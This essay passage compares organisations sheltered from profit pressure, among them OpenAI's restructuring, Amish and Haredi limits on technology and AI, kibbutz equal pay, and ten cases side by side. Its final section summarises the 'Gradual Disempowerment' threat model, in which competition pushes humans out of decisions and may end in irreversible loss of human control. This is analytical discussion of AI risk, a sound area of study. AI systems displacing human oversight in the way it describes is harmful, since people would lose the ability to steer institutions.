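Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity he had helped to fund. He wanted about $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a jury in California took less than two hours to reject his claims, and the judge dismissed them. According to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he had missed the time limits for suing, which were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and the competition law part of the case remained open.

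The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise to donors. It showed how hard it is for a private person to enforce that promise when a conversion happens in stages. Each stage may look too modest to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline for suing over the early stages may pass before the overall change is clear. Attorneys general have more power than donors to enforce the promise, and they can act before a deal closes.

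OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that Brockman said in November that the company was ready to list in 2027. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reports that in December OpenAI was still seeking $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier hoping for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

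A listing would let the foundation sell shares for cash. Buyers would have no vote on the company's directors as long as the foundation kept its Class N shares, and the agreement with California lets the foundation's board decide whether to give those up. The foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control. That leaves time to go to court, but the agreement gives the state no veto.

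## The Amish and the kibbutz: communities that choose their technology or share their income

The OpenAI Foundation can refuse a technology, but nearly all its money depends on sales of that technology. Amish churches in North America have refused useful machines for about a century, and their members work more and live less comfortably as a result. Members of Israel's kibbutzim, rural communities that began mostly as farms, shared their income equally and for decades borrowed on easy terms with the state's help. The Amish population has more than doubled since 2000, while most kibbutzim have given up equal sharing.

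The Amish are Christians with roots among the Anabaptists of Switzerland and Alsace, who baptised adults instead of infants. They began to settle in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. They dress plainly, travel mostly by horse and buggy, and try to keep some distance from the society around them.

### How a church district decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, has its own rules, and no central body makes rules for all the Amish. The Amish call a district's rules the Ordnung, the German word for order. They are mostly unwritten and cover clothes and buggies as well as machines. *The Amish* (2013), a general account by the scholars Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt, describes how the Amish bargain with modern life, accepting some inventions, rejecting others and altering many.

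The Amish often try a new technology before their leaders rule on it, as Kraybill explains in WUNC's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* (2013). If neighbours object, the ministers can raise the matter at a council meeting, which most districts hold twice a year before communion. At the meeting, members say whether they accept the Ordnung, and a serious disagreement can postpone communion. A baptised member who keeps a forbidden device can expect visits from the ministers and eventually excommunication and shunning, in which other members limit their dealings with that person. Each district chooses its ministers by lot, and they are unpaid and live under the same rules.

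The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. Kraybill says they ask whether it will strengthen their life together or pull it apart, so a safe and profitable machine can still be rejected. The researcher Jameson Wetmore, quoted in UnHerd, says the Amish use their neighbours as an experiment, watching what a technology does to them before deciding.

Many of the resulting rules look odd but make sense given what they prevent. A tractor in the field would let a farmer work more land with less help from his neighbours, so some districts allow tractors only at the barn, to power other machines. Owning a car would let members live and work far apart, whereas hiring a non-Amish driver costs money on every trip. A telephone in a shed shared by several families can be used to call a vet but doesn't interrupt dinner. The Young Center, which studies Anabaptist groups at Elizabethtown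 College in Pennsylvania, argues that such distinctions have helped to slow social change.

Amish workshops often use a diesel engine to compress air, which is piped to saws and sanders fitted with air-driven motors in place of their electric ones. This lets a shop use modern tools without connecting to the public grid. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, notes that the rules loosen with distance from the home, so a builder may use equipment at a customer's site that his church would not allow in his own workshop. Kraybill calls working around restrictions in ways the community can accept "Amish hacking", according to Michigan Public (2013).

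A man who sells a stripped-down computer to Amish and similar businesses told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year. It runs free office, design and route-planning software. Buyers queued for it when he first showed it at a trade fair, but some communities banned it because it was too much like an ordinary computer.

### Living without a rescuer

Amish families and businesses have hard budgets. Relatives and church members help rebuild a burnt barn or pay a hospital bill, and in some communities trustees take over the accounts of a member who can't pay his debts. But nobody makes up a business's losses year after year, so the members bear the extra cost of doing without some machines.

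Family labour covers much of it. Suppose a dairy farm has $50,000 a year left after paying for feed, land and equipment, but needs two more workers. An owner who hires them at $40,000 each loses $30,000 a year. A family whose teenage children do the work can live on the $50,000, especially if it grows much of its food and makes its own clothes.

The law makes this easier by letting Amish children leave school early. Wisconsin required schooling until 16 and fined three fathers $5 each for keeping children of 14 and 15 at home after eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. It accepted that high school would expose the children to values that threatened the Amish way of life, and noted that the Amish looked after their own members. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not asked most of the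 children what they wanted.

Amish schools cost little because parents maintain the building and the teacher is usually a young Amish woman on modest pay. Amish landowners also pay the property taxes that fund public schools, so they probably pay the state more for schooling than they receive from it.

Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from social security in 1965. The Supreme Court refused in 1982 to extend the exemption to Amish employers and their Amish workers, but Congress extended it to them in 1988. A self-employed Amish carpenter who earns $60,000 saves about $8,500 a year in tax. He gives up social security's pension and medical insurance, so his family and church have to support him in old age. The exemption therefore helps a community with many young workers and few old people much more than it would help an ageing one.

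### Growth and the move out of farming

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish adults and children lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. They founded 43 new settlements in a year, and no existing settlement dissolved. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. If five children per couple grow up and 85 per cent join, each couple leaves about 4.25 members, so membership roughly doubles every generation.

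The Young Center gives a doubling time of about 20 years for the Amish population. The doubling time would be about 22 years at the average growth rate since 2017, and about 28 years at last year's rate of 2.5 per cent. A single year's estimate may be unreliable, but growth appears to have slowed.

The horse-and-buggy Wenger Mennonites, a group related to the Amish, have grown although they limit technology more strictly than many Amish do. According to Penn State University Press, they started with 50 dissenters and numbered 16,000 after nearly 80 years, and they typically keep at least 95 per cent of their young people. They grew by more than 7 per cent a year, too fast to come from births alone, so many others must have joined the original 50.

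The Amish population has outgrown the farmland its families can afford. In WKSU's *Wooster Researchers Examine the Complexities of Amish Life in the 21st Century*, the anthropologist David McConnell says that only about one Amish man in seven still makes a living from farming. Large mechanised farms have also made it harder for small ones to compete. A conservative bishop told the Amish farmer David Kline that his church had limited farm technology so much that people "just gave up" farming, the work the limits were supposed to protect.

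Many former farmers now run businesses that sell to outsiders. Ernest Hershberger's furniture factory in Ohio runs on a diesel engine, and its workers time every movement with stopwatches to remove waste. Stephen Stoltzfus, whose 19 employees in Pennsylvania build sheds and pool houses using power from solar panels and a diesel generator, told WUNC that his firm seemed able to compete with rivals on the grid. These owners face selection by profit like other businesses. WUNC cited the move from farming to business as one reason the Amish were adopting technology faster by 2013.

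### Chatbots by flip phone

AI has reached some Amish businesses in the same way. New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) describes the Wengerds, an extended family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, helped his church decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. He has used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note.

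According to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Amish men in the county use chatbots mainly for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication firm employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John liked that he couldn't reach a chatbot from bed. The church's old distinction between workshop and home, made for other technologies, also limits how they use AI.

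The titles of these articles exaggerate how common this is. In Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, the historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 of some 40,000 people. But the article also shows how a rule about devices can fail. Lewis Wengerd, 21, belonged to a church that had banned smartphones but allowed flip phones. He used his to ring ChatGPT's telephone number for information about an excavating machine, and so got much the same service as a smartphone would have given him.

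Amish churches will probably keep AI out of homes and schools for longer than most Americans will. Keeping it out of the office is harder if customers expect quick price quotes and competitors use AI to prepare them. A shop that uses AI in its office could still go back to paper if its bookkeeper understands the accounts. In the next generation, that may depend on whether young clerks learn to do the work without AI.

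### Rabbis against chatbots

Haredi (strictly Orthodox) rabbis have made more formal rulings on AI. On 4 January 2026 more than a dozen senior rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast and agreed to promote phones that block AI services. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that they were alarmed to learn that people could ring or text chatbots from phones with no internet connection. In Israel, a rabbinic committee can block numbers on approved phones, but the United States has no such body.

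Besides objecting to indecent content, the rabbis worry that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will cope badly with friction in marriage and friendship (Keene, *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*). They also hold that studying the Torah, the core of Jewish scripture, is valuable because of the effort it takes, so a ready-made commentary defeats the purpose.

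In February the Gur dynasty, a Hasidic group (a branch of Haredi Judaism whose followers are loyal to a particular rabbinic family), went further than the Amish churches in Holmes County. Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* reports that Gur banned any conversation with AI, including for work or with a company's automated customer service. It allowed supervised use of some tools that only produce output, such as images. In May the leader of the Satmar Hasidim told followers to report anyone with access to AI, according to Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns*.

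The bans seem to have had limited effect so far. NEWSru.co.il (2026), relaying the Times of Israel, cites an informal 2025 survey in which 94 per cent of American ultra-Orthodox respondents used AI weekly. Such a survey probably attracts people who are already online, so the true share may be much lower. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, also found that AI had entered Haredi society in Israel. In 2012, 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet, but the community later settled for filtered access because many families came to depend on online trade.

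The Amish may find it easier than Haredi communities do to enforce their rules. Members of an Amish district, which has 20 to 40 households, approve the rules and see one another constantly. Haredi rabbis issue rulings for much larger and more scattered communities, and The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* points out that no central body can bind them all. But Amish districts have not yet had to enforce a general ban on AI at work, so the comparison is untested.

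### The kibbutz: equal shares and borrowed money

The first kibbutz dates from 1910. Members of a traditional kibbutz owned almost nothing individually, ate in a common dining hall and received about the same whether they managed the factory or washed the dishes. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky asks why kibbutzim lasted for most of a century even though skilled members could earn more elsewhere.

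Part of his answer is that equal sharing works as insurance, which people value when they can't predict who will fall ill or do well. Members also believed in the ideal and could see who was shirking. A member who left took little of the common wealth, unlike a worker in a plywood cooperative, who could sell a share.

Common wealth therefore helped to keep skilled members, and debt had the opposite effect. Suppose that 60 members of a kibbutz each produce 100,000 shekels a year and 40 skilled members each produce 200,000. If the skilled members could earn 200,000 elsewhere, the cost of staying would be:

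| The kibbutz's finances | Each member's share | Cost of staying for a skilled member |
|---|---|---|
| Assets bring in another 3 million a year | 170,000 | 30,000 |
| No assets or debts | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| Debts cost 3 million a year | 110,000 | 90,000 |
| Same debts, after half the skilled members leave | 87,500 | 112,500 |

Each departure gives the remaining skilled members more reason to leave.

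Governments led by the Labour movement had long given the kibbutzim land and cheap credit, and high inflation reduced the real value of their debts. In 1985, after inflation had passed 400 per cent, Israel adopted a stabilisation programme. Real interest rates rose sharply, and many kibbutzim could not repay their loans. In 1989 the government and the banks agreed to write off part of the debt and reschedule much of the rest. Outside money had therefore helped to create the debt problem before it reduced the consequences for the kibbutzim.

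In *The Limits of Equality*, Abramitzky (2008) linked Israeli census records from 1983 and 1995. He found that more educated kibbutz members and those in better-paid occupations were more likely to leave. People who moved to a kibbutz from outside had tended to earn less than others before they moved. Richer kibbutzim kept more of their equality, which supports his view that shared wealth discouraged members from leaving.

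From the late 1990s many kibbutzim began to pay members according to the market value of their work and to tax higher earners to fund a minimum income for everyone. By about 2010 roughly three quarters had made a change of this kind. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy found that pupils did better at school in kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay early, particularly pupils whose parents had little education. Nearly all kibbutzim survived as communities, and some wealthy ones still share equally. Loss of faith in socialism also contributed to the move to unequal pay, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the debts.

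Amish families, by contrast, keep what their farms and shops earn. A talented furniture maker can become wealthy without leaving the church, although the church expects him not to show it off. Amish children also finish school at about 14, so they have less to gain from leaving than the well-educated children of a kibbutz. Unequal incomes and limited education have both helped the Amish avoid the kibbutz's loss of skilled people.

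### What the Amish need from outsiders

The Amish depend on the surrounding society for many things besides regular subsidies. They need farmland they can afford and customers with money for handmade furniture. Their schools end at eighth grade, so they train no doctors of their own and use ordinary hospitals. They buy engines, solar panels and medicines that others design. They refuse military service, and EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists the draft among their legal exemptions, so other people would have to defend the country in a war.

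Their right to live as they do also depends on courts and legislatures that most Amish people do little to influence. Outside law can also protect members from their own leaders. WPXI's *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders* describes Amish women in Ohio who accuse church leaders of covering up abuse, and a bishop whom police arrested for allegedly failing to report it. Men hold all the church offices, and a person who leaves after baptism may lose contact with family. The high retention rate therefore reflects what people may lose by leaving as well as satisfaction with Amish life.

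### Hanson's argument about insular, fertile groups

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks groups like the Amish may outlast the societies around them. In essays such as *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or disappear. Trade, schooling and mass media have since merged most of them into one large culture that changes quickly and has few rivals, so its mistakes can persist. He considers birth rates too low to replace the population one of the worst of these mistakes. Groups that have many children and are too insular to copy their neighbours would then form a growing share of humanity. The reasoning resembles Alchian's account of firms, with children in place of profit. Hanson does not welcome this outcome, because he expects such groups to innovate less.

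Projections of the Amish population depend heavily on the growth rate. If the population doubled every 20 years, it would reach about 430 million in 200 years, but at last year's growth rate, which implies doubling every 28 years, it would reach about 60 million.

Birth rates can also change while a group stays separate. The Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, live in colonies that share property. Their women averaged about ten children in the mid-twentieth century but only about half as many a few decades later. Amish families may also have fewer children as more of them earn their living from wages and businesses, where children's labour is worth less than on a farm. Hanson could reply that a group with five children per couple would shrink only if fewer than 40 per cent of the children stayed, assuming all five grew up and had families of their own.

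A more serious difficulty is that insular groups depend on the people they are supposed to replace. A small group can rely on others for hospitals, defence and customers, but a group that made up half the population would have to provide much more of this itself. It would need its own doctors and engineers, so at least some of its children would need longer schooling, which might weaken the separation that keeps the group together.

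Exemptions also become harder to defend as a group grows. Israel's Haredim have many children and make up more than an eighth of the population. They also receive public money for religious study, so their way of life depends on taxpayers much more than that of the Amish. In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for continuing to exempt Haredi religious students from conscription. The Amish are about one in 800 Americans, so few of their neighbours would notice the cost of exempting them.

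## What the ten cases have in common and where they differ

Something weakened selection by profit in all ten cases, but who paid and how much varied widely. Few researchers measured a cost gap directly, so the third column of the table often gives the nearest available figure.

| Case | Who covers the extra cost | Size, where known | How long | What ended or weakened the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
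| Hungary's state firms | Profitable state firms, through taxes; also banks and customers | No gap measured; 24% of firms lost money before state help in 1980 | About 40 years | The government cut subsidies after 1990 |
| China's state firms | Banks that lend cheaply; the state as owner | Listed firms about 30% less productive than private ones | Since the 1950s | Officials sold or closed most small firms from the late 1990s |
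| Nonprofit and public American hospitals | Taxpayers | No clear gap between nonprofit and for-profit | Over a century | Closures and sales, especially of public hospitals |
| Plywood cooperatives and Mondragon | Members, in slumps; at Mondragon, also other cooperatives | Plywood cooperatives perhaps 6–14% more productive than rivals | About 70 years; Mondragon since 1956 | Members sold up and logs became dear; Mondragon refused more help for Fagor |
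| Olive oil mills in Jaén | The owning families | No profit data; about 16% fewer tons sold | Records cover 1944–98 | Later generations cared less about control |
| American public schools | Taxpayers | Unknown | Since the nineteenth century | Budget cuts after 2008; charter schools and vouchers |
| Reserved work on ships, docks and petrol pumps | Customers | A tanker costs about four times the foreign price; petrol about 4 cents more a gallon | Ships since 1817; pumps since 1949 | Pipelines and trucks; a shortage of attendants in Oregon |
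| Building societies | Earlier members, whose reserves earned no dividend | None found; costs lower relative to income than banks' | Since 1775 | Members voted for windfalls |
| OpenAI | Donors, then investors | $45 billion of cash use expected in 2026 | 2015–19 without investors | The cost of computing |
| The Amish and the kibbutz | Amish families, through their own work; skilled kibbutz members, lenders and the state | Unmeasured | Amish limits for about a century; equal kibbutz pay mostly until about 2000 | Dear farmland for the Amish; debt and departures for the kibbutz |

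### Which cases have a cost gap

The plywood cooperatives and the building societies lasted for generations with no visible cost gap. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, gives a reason why such firms can be efficient. Any group a firm deals with, whether investors, workers, suppliers or customers, could own it. The owners bear the costs of ownership, such as supervising managers and agreeing on decisions. Contracting with the other groups is also costly, because each side may take advantage of the other. The most efficient owner is the group that makes the sum of ownership and contracting costs lowest.

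Suppose a mill owned by investors spends 8 on supervising its workers and 2 on the costs of ownership, 10 in all. If its workers owned it, it would spend 5 on reassuring lenders and 3 on meetings and disputes, 8 in all. If the workers did very different jobs and quarrelled over pay, the 3 might rise to 7, bringing the total to 12, and investor ownership would be cheaper.

Nonprofit hospitals are harder to place. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025) argues that a shared purpose can replace monitoring by shareholders, because managers and staff who believe in their work need less supervision. *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), a summary of the theory on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, presents nonprofit business as an example of prolonged economic success but largely leaves out tax. A tax exemption could keep a nonprofit open even if nobody in it had a sense of purpose, so a nonprofit's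 long survival doesn't show which explanation is right.

Comparisons of hospital behavior are more useful. *Soft Budget Constraints and Ownership* accounted for soft budgets and still found that for-profit hospitals had higher death rates than others and more often dropped the safety-net services that poor patients depend on. Duggan had concluded that soft budgets were the critical difference between types of hospital. Both results could be right if nonprofits pursue extra payments as eagerly as for-profits do but are slower to cut care.

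Whether the Amish have a cost gap depends on how one values a family's own work. Some farms would lose money if that work were valued at a hired hand's wage, so the family is covering a gap. Amish workshops that pay employees and sell at market prices seem to cover their costs.

There may be hardly any gap yet for schools and docks. Nobody has shown that software can replace a year of ordinary teaching, and automated terminals often save on wages but work more slowly. OpenAI had no cheaper rival either, since its competitors needed the same kind of computers, but it lacked a way to pay for the computers it needed.

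### Who pays, and for how long

The ten cases differ in who bears the cost. Taxpayers and lenders support public schools, public hospitals and China's state firms, and they once supported the kibbutzim. In Jaén, the owners accepted a low return. Workers bear the cost in Amish families and, during slumps, in cooperatives. Customers pay for American ships and petrol attendants. OpenAI's investors differ from all of these because they expect their money back with a profit.

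Support seems to last longest when nobody has to approve it each year. Drivers pay for the Jones Act in the price of fuel, hospitals keep their tax exemptions without an annual vote, and Chinese banks can lend cheaply without adding to the state budget. American schools are an exception, because their support has lasted for generations even though districts have to pass a budget every year. Most families use the schools, so voters have a direct reason to keep paying.

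Supporters' money does not always produce the services it is meant to fund. NBER's *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary of Duggan's work, reports that California's hospitals received several billion federal dollars over five years to treat the poor, and that virtually none of the money led to more medical care.

### What organisations need instead of profit

An organisation that does not need to make a profit still needs someone's approval. For a state firm, that person is often the official who supervises it. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that officials prefer to keep a failing firm running and gamble on its recovery, because selling it would mean admitting failure.

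Suppose selling the firm today would mean recording a loss of 40 million yuan. If the official keeps the firm, it has a one in five chance of recovering fully and a four in five chance of ending up with a loss of 70 million. The expected loss from keeping it is 56 million, so the state would do better to sell. But if any recorded loss would end the official's career, only keeping the firm offers a chance of avoiding that.

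It is less clear what Hungarian ministries rewarded. Kornai and Matits (1984) examined four common suspicions about which firms the state favoured: those in priority sectors, large firms, some 45 or 50 big firms that the authorities had selected for special attention in the early 1970s, and firms whose managers had good connections. The data neither proved nor refuted any of them. The only pattern Kornai and Matits could confirm was levelling, which raised the profits of weak firms and reduced those of strong ones, so a manager gained little by doing much better than average.

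Local governments may keep a hospital open because of its location. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that rural hospitals were more likely than urban ones to be government-owned and to have many empty beds. A private owner would have less reason to keep such a hospital open.

In a building society or a cooperative, a proposal needs enough votes to pass, but it can win them without benefiting the members as a whole. For example, a conversion could pass if it gave many savers a little and cost a smaller number of borrowers a lot. A family firm needs a relative who wants to take over, and Danish and British-led research suggests that such a relative often manages worse than an outsider would.

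Amish churches depend on keeping their young people. Suppose couples in two churches each raise five children, and 85 per cent stay in one church and 60 per cent in the other. Membership grows by a factor of 2.125 per generation in the first church and 1.5 in the second. After three generations, the first is almost ten times its original size and the second a little over three times. Rules that keep young people therefore spread even if they lower members' incomes. The same process favours rules that make leaving painful.

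### How shelter ends

Shelter ended or weakened in these cases in five main ways:

- The people who paid ran short of money themselves.
- Members or managers could turn the organisation's accumulated value into cash.
- The organisation needed more capital than its supporters could provide.
- Customers found a substitute for what it sold.
- Its ablest people left.

A crisis at the payer explains much of what happened in Hungary, the kibbutzim and China's small state firms. *Fire Sale* (Rosen, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profits of China's industrial state firms fell from 15 per cent of national output in 1978 to under 2 per cent in 1997. Local governments therefore had little revenue to lose by selling their firms, and many expected to collect more in tax from private ones.

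A shortage of money does not always end support, however. American school spending fell after 2008 and later recovered. China's local governments are short of money again, and senior officials began privately discussing sales of state infrastructure in 2024. Rosen and colleagues estimate that selling a tenth of state firms' assets could raise 11 to 21 per cent of a year's national output. But they don't think a sale is the most likely outcome, because privatisation has effectively stopped since 2012.

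Even in Hungary, some failing firms survived the end of subsidies. *Hungary's Bankruptcy Experience, 1992-93* found that creditors did almost anything to avoid filing for liquidation, and that firms in liquidation were likely to survive indefinitely.

The building societies and some plywood cooperatives lost their shelter because their members had a chance to cash in. Herbst et al. (2016) give more examples from finance, where the New York Stock Exchange and Mastercard changed from cooperatives to investor-owned firms in 2006 and Visa soon followed. The olive mills partly fit this pattern, because a distant cousin had more to gain from a sale than a founder who ran the mill. Who can legally take money out also matters. A member who left a kibbutz received little of its wealth, and a charity has no members to pay.

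Only OpenAI clearly gave up its original form because it needed capital. Several building societies gave the same reason, but those that converted had more capital than those that did not. A lack of capital stopped many workers from founding a plywood mill, but it rarely ended one that was already running.

Substitutes took business from American ships and are starting to take it from New Jersey's petrol attendants. The plywood mills instead lost buyers to cheaper plywood from another region, and the conventional mills of the Northwest closed too.

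The kibbutz is the clearest example of a community that lost its most able members. At OpenAI, most of the staff threatened to leave, and the threat was enough to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal. Mondragon has lost strong firms rather than strong individuals.

Protected jobs can also run short of workers. Station owners in Oregon could not find enough people to pump petrol under the state's ban on self-service. The same shortage has developed more slowly in Japanese rice farming, because most farmers' children found better work.

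These causes also feed one another. The kibbutzim's debts came first, and they made it more expensive for skilled members to stay.

### Market share and jobs

A sheltered sector can keep its market while losing workers. American ships still carry all the cargo that moves by sea between American ports, but there are about half as many of them as in 2000. Japan's farmers kept nearly the whole rice market while their numbers fell by more than half.

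State firms' share of jobs can also fall faster than their share of output. Rosen and colleagues report that state firms' share of all Chinese employment fell from 24 per cent in 1996 to 7 per cent in 2003. Jurzyk and Ruane report that state firms' share of industrial output fell from 50 to 30 per cent between 1998 and 2005. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different years and different parts of the economy.

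State firms' assets have since grown quickly. China Daily's *China's SOEs see healthy growth in 2021-2025 period* (2026) reports that they grew 10.5 per cent a year, or about 65 per cent over five years, to 387 trillion yuan. This growth does not mean that the lost jobs came back, because power stations and data centres need a lot of capital but few workers.

Two sheltered groups of American hospitals have fared differently in the same market. The table counts community hospitals, roughly the ordinary hospitals open to the public. The 1975 figures come from the federal table *Hospitals, beds, and occupancy rates* (2017), with public hospitals calculated by subtraction. The later figures come from the American Hospital Association (2018) and its *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026).

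| Owner | 1975 | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 3,339 (57%) | 2,849 (59%) | 2,984 (58%) |
| For-profit | 775 (13%) | 1,035 (21%) | 1,224 (24%) |
| State or local government | 1,761 (30%) | 956 (20%) | 913 (18%) |

Nonprofits kept their share of hospitals for half a century, while the number of public hospitals nearly halved. A tax exemption that no one had to renew protected hospitals better than a county's readiness to cover deficits. The model in Herbst et al. implies that stronger competition makes nonprofits less efficient relative to for-profit firms. The steady nonprofit share offers little support for that prediction but is only weak evidence against it, because tax advantages may have made up for lost efficiency. The counts also don't account for hospital size.

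Public schools still teach about nine in ten pupils and employ about two and a half times as many people per pupil as they did in 1950.

Members of the plywood cooperatives kept their jobs in a shrinking sector by taking pay cuts in bad years, for as long as their mill stayed open. Unlike sailors on American ships, they had both a vote on layoffs and a personal reason to avoid them.

### The limits of ten cases

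Long-lived organisations attract researchers, so the cases probably make shelter look more durable than it is. Nobody has a list of all the communities that tried to limit machines. Suppose 1,000 tried and ten lasted a century. A researcher who studied those ten might find that all had strict rules and small congregations, but the 990 that failed might have had them too.

Cooperatives allow a fairer test, because some records include the firms that closed. *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (Olsen, 2013) reviewed research on survival and concluded that cooperatives are rare because people start few of them, not because they perform worse. Olsen attributed the low number of new cooperatives to the shortage of money, the need for founders to share profits, and the difficulty of organising a group. He called this explanation incomplete, because workers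 could avoid these obstacles by taking over an existing firm.

Some endings also attract more attention than others. Fagor, Northern Rock and OpenAI all made headlines, whereas an olive mill that closes because nobody wants to inherit it is recorded only in a register. The cases therefore can't show how often each kind of ending occurs.

Six of the ten cases are wholly or mainly American, so most of the evidence comes from one country. Law and technology also matter. According to a review of Hansmann's book *The Ownership of Enterprise*, he mainly argues that we can't make broad generalisations about which form of ownership is most efficient, because the answer depends on economics, politics, technology and culture.

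The cases are not independent of one another either. Israel stabilised its currency in 1985, Britain passed its Building Societies Act in 1986, Hungary cut subsidies in the early 1990s and China sold its small state firms from the late 1990s. Governments in many countries were exposing protected organisations to competition in those years, and they often copied each other. Four of the ten shelters may have ended or weakened partly because of that change in policy, and the list might have been different in a period when governments favoured protection.

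## Would sheltered sectors keep people in control as AI spreads?

In nearly all ten cases, the sheltered organisations' cheaper rivals still needed workers, who could strike or quit. This was true of private Chinese factories, plywood mills in the American South and foreign shipyards. If AI learns to do most kinds of work, the cheapest rival may need hardly anyone. Whether people still run anything important might then depend on sectors where selection by profit is weak.

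### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot work without people. A government needs people to run the economy, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so it gains from educating its citizens and keeping their consent. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey orders. Companies also depend on people, since about 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour and household spending makes up about 70 per cent.

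AI could remove the second reason. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would lose little of it if its citizens were sick, uneducated or out of work. Citizens could still vote, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers would have more money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another.

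Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase acts more slowly than one that lets software decide, and it loses business, so selection by profit favors companies that reduce human control. This can happen without an AI system that seeks power or any single decision to hand power over. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be irreversible and could even end in human extinction.

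History gives the argument mixed support. Slave owners depended on the work of enslaved people and treated them brutally, so being needed does not ensure good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have often harmed people, but argue that the institutions' dependence on people limited the harm. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Pensioners can vote, and most working people expect to retire, which suggests that elections could protect people for some time after the economy stopped needing their work.

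If competition pushes people out of decisions, organisations that face little competition could keep people in charge for longer. A public hospital does not usually close as soon as a cheaper rival appears, so its board could keep doctors making the decisions as long as someone paid the extra cost. The sector would then preserve some human skill and authority while the rest of the economy automated.

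### Who expects shelter to slow AI

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects sheltered sectors to adopt AI slowly, though he regards this as a weakness. His blog post *The uneven effects of AI on the American economy* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) predicts heavy pressure to adopt AI in competitive industries and little in much of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector, where organisations close slowly or never. Donors may not notice for years that a charity is failing, and some will already have left it money in their wills.

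Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, added that cost disease makes such sectors a growing share of the economy. He also thinks that the human steps in a process matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of the approval process would determine how many reached patients. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported Cowen's estimate from the spring of 2026 that 40 to 50 per cent of American output would be very slow to adjust. Cowen expects AI to raise annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, though he has called the extra half point "very much a guess". After 30 years, it would make the economy about 16 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

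The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar prediction. Fortune (2023) reported his view that AI would not take people's jobs, because innovation was "virtually forbidden" in much of the economy, including education, health care and housing. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he gains if governments loosen these restrictions and if voters worry less about unemployment.

Both men were predicting how fast AI would spread, not who would be in control. A university that adopts AI ten years late may still hand its admissions decisions over to it. Rules that forbid innovation may also protect an incumbent company without protecting its staff's authority.

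### How large the gap could become

Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year and spends 100 of it on a sector that people run. The table shows how the cost gap changes as an automated equivalent becomes cheaper and the country becomes richer.

| Situation | Total output | Human-run sector | Automated equivalent | Gap as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a little cheaper | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 2% |
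| AI is far cheaper | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Output triples, and pay in the sector rises by half | 3,000 | 150 | 10 | 4.7% |
| Output triples, and so does pay in the sector | 3,000 | 300 | 10 | 9.7% |

A mill whose rivals could sell at a tenth of its price would soon close unless someone paid nearly all its costs. A country sheltering a sector is in a better position, because the gap between the sector's costs and its rivals' prices can never exceed those costs. Andreessen has described a future in which things that once cost $100 sell for a penny, according to Fortune (2025). Even then, the gap in the second row would rise only from 9 to 10 per cent of output.

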